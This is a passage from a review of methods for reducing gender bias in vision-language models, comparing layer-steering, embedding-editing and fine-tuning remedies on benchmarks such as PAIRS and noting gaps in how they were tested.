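Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, asked generative VLMs questions such as which gender can do a better job as a computer scientist, with options that included "male", "female" and "equal". They counted an answer as fair if it treated the genders as equal. They read off the answer at each of the last ten layers and found that fairness went up and down, then dropped suddenly at the final layer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also found abrupt changes near the end of the network, though in a different measure.

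The remedy, RES-FAIR, takes two intermediate vectors from each of these layers and passes each one directly to the model's output stage. If the answer is fair, the vector goes into a fair group, and otherwise into a biased group. Averaging the vectors in each group gives a fair direction and a biased direction. While the model is running, RES-FAIR removes the part of each layer's output that lies along the biased direction, much as Marin-Llobet and colleagues removed a gender direction from Qwen2-VL's visual tokens. It then strengthens the part along the fair direction.

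The printed formula for the strengthening step keeps only the part of each vector that lies along the fair direction, which would make every vector a multiple of that direction. A model changed this way could hardly answer general questions about pictures, so the version actually used probably keeps more of the original vector.

On the PAIRS images, the share of fair answers about gender rose from 75% to 86% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 55% to 68% in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Accuracy on a general test of questions about pictures fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points in any of the four models tested. This is a much smaller drop than fine-tuning caused, but the two studies used different models, benchmarks and definitions of bias.

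### Activities, visible gender and other questions

Of these remedies, only DebiasLens has separate results for activities, and it helped less with activities than with occupations. Lan and colleagues included "good at cooking" along with "computer scientist" and "cleaner", but reported only averages over all labels. The fine-tuning study covered traits, skills and occupations. None of the studies tested whether a remedy helps a model identify which of two people is cooking.

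A useful remedy must also leave a model able to identify a woman cooking when the picture clearly shows one. An and colleagues come closest to testing this. A classifier could still identify gender from 95.2% of the altered embeddings, compared with 95.9% of the originals, but this doesn't show that a model would use the information correctly in an answer. Lan and colleagues asked models 20 questions about average differences between men and women, such as which have more muscle mass. No model's score changed by more than one question, but these questions test general knowledge, not whether the model recognises the person in a picture.

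The fine-tuning study checked gender recognition only before training. Weng and colleagues' remedy mixes the features of a man's and a woman's face, which could make gender harder to recognise, but they measured only object detection.

Little evidence shows whether the bias returns when the model is asked a different kind of question. The fine-tuning study used new items and wordings but kept the same "yes", "no" and "unsure" format. Lan and colleagues took their directions from one image collection and applied them successfully to another, but with the same kind of question. They announced a test with free-form answers but reported no result.

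DebiasLens had mixed results on new pictures. For activities, CLIP's skew fell from 26.8 to 17.7 on PAIRS but rose from 10.2 to 11.9 on another collection, PATA. On SB-Bench, which uses a different question format, InternVL2-8B's accuracy on gender questions rose from 83.8% to 86.7%.

Remedies that change only the input, such as synthetic example images or visual normalisation, leave the association in the model, so another prompt could still trigger it. Another prompt could also trigger it after DebiasLens, since gender remains almost as easy to read from the embeddings as before. To check, researchers would have to test the same model before and after a remedy with several questions, such as who is cooking, what gender a cook seen from behind is, and who should make dinner.
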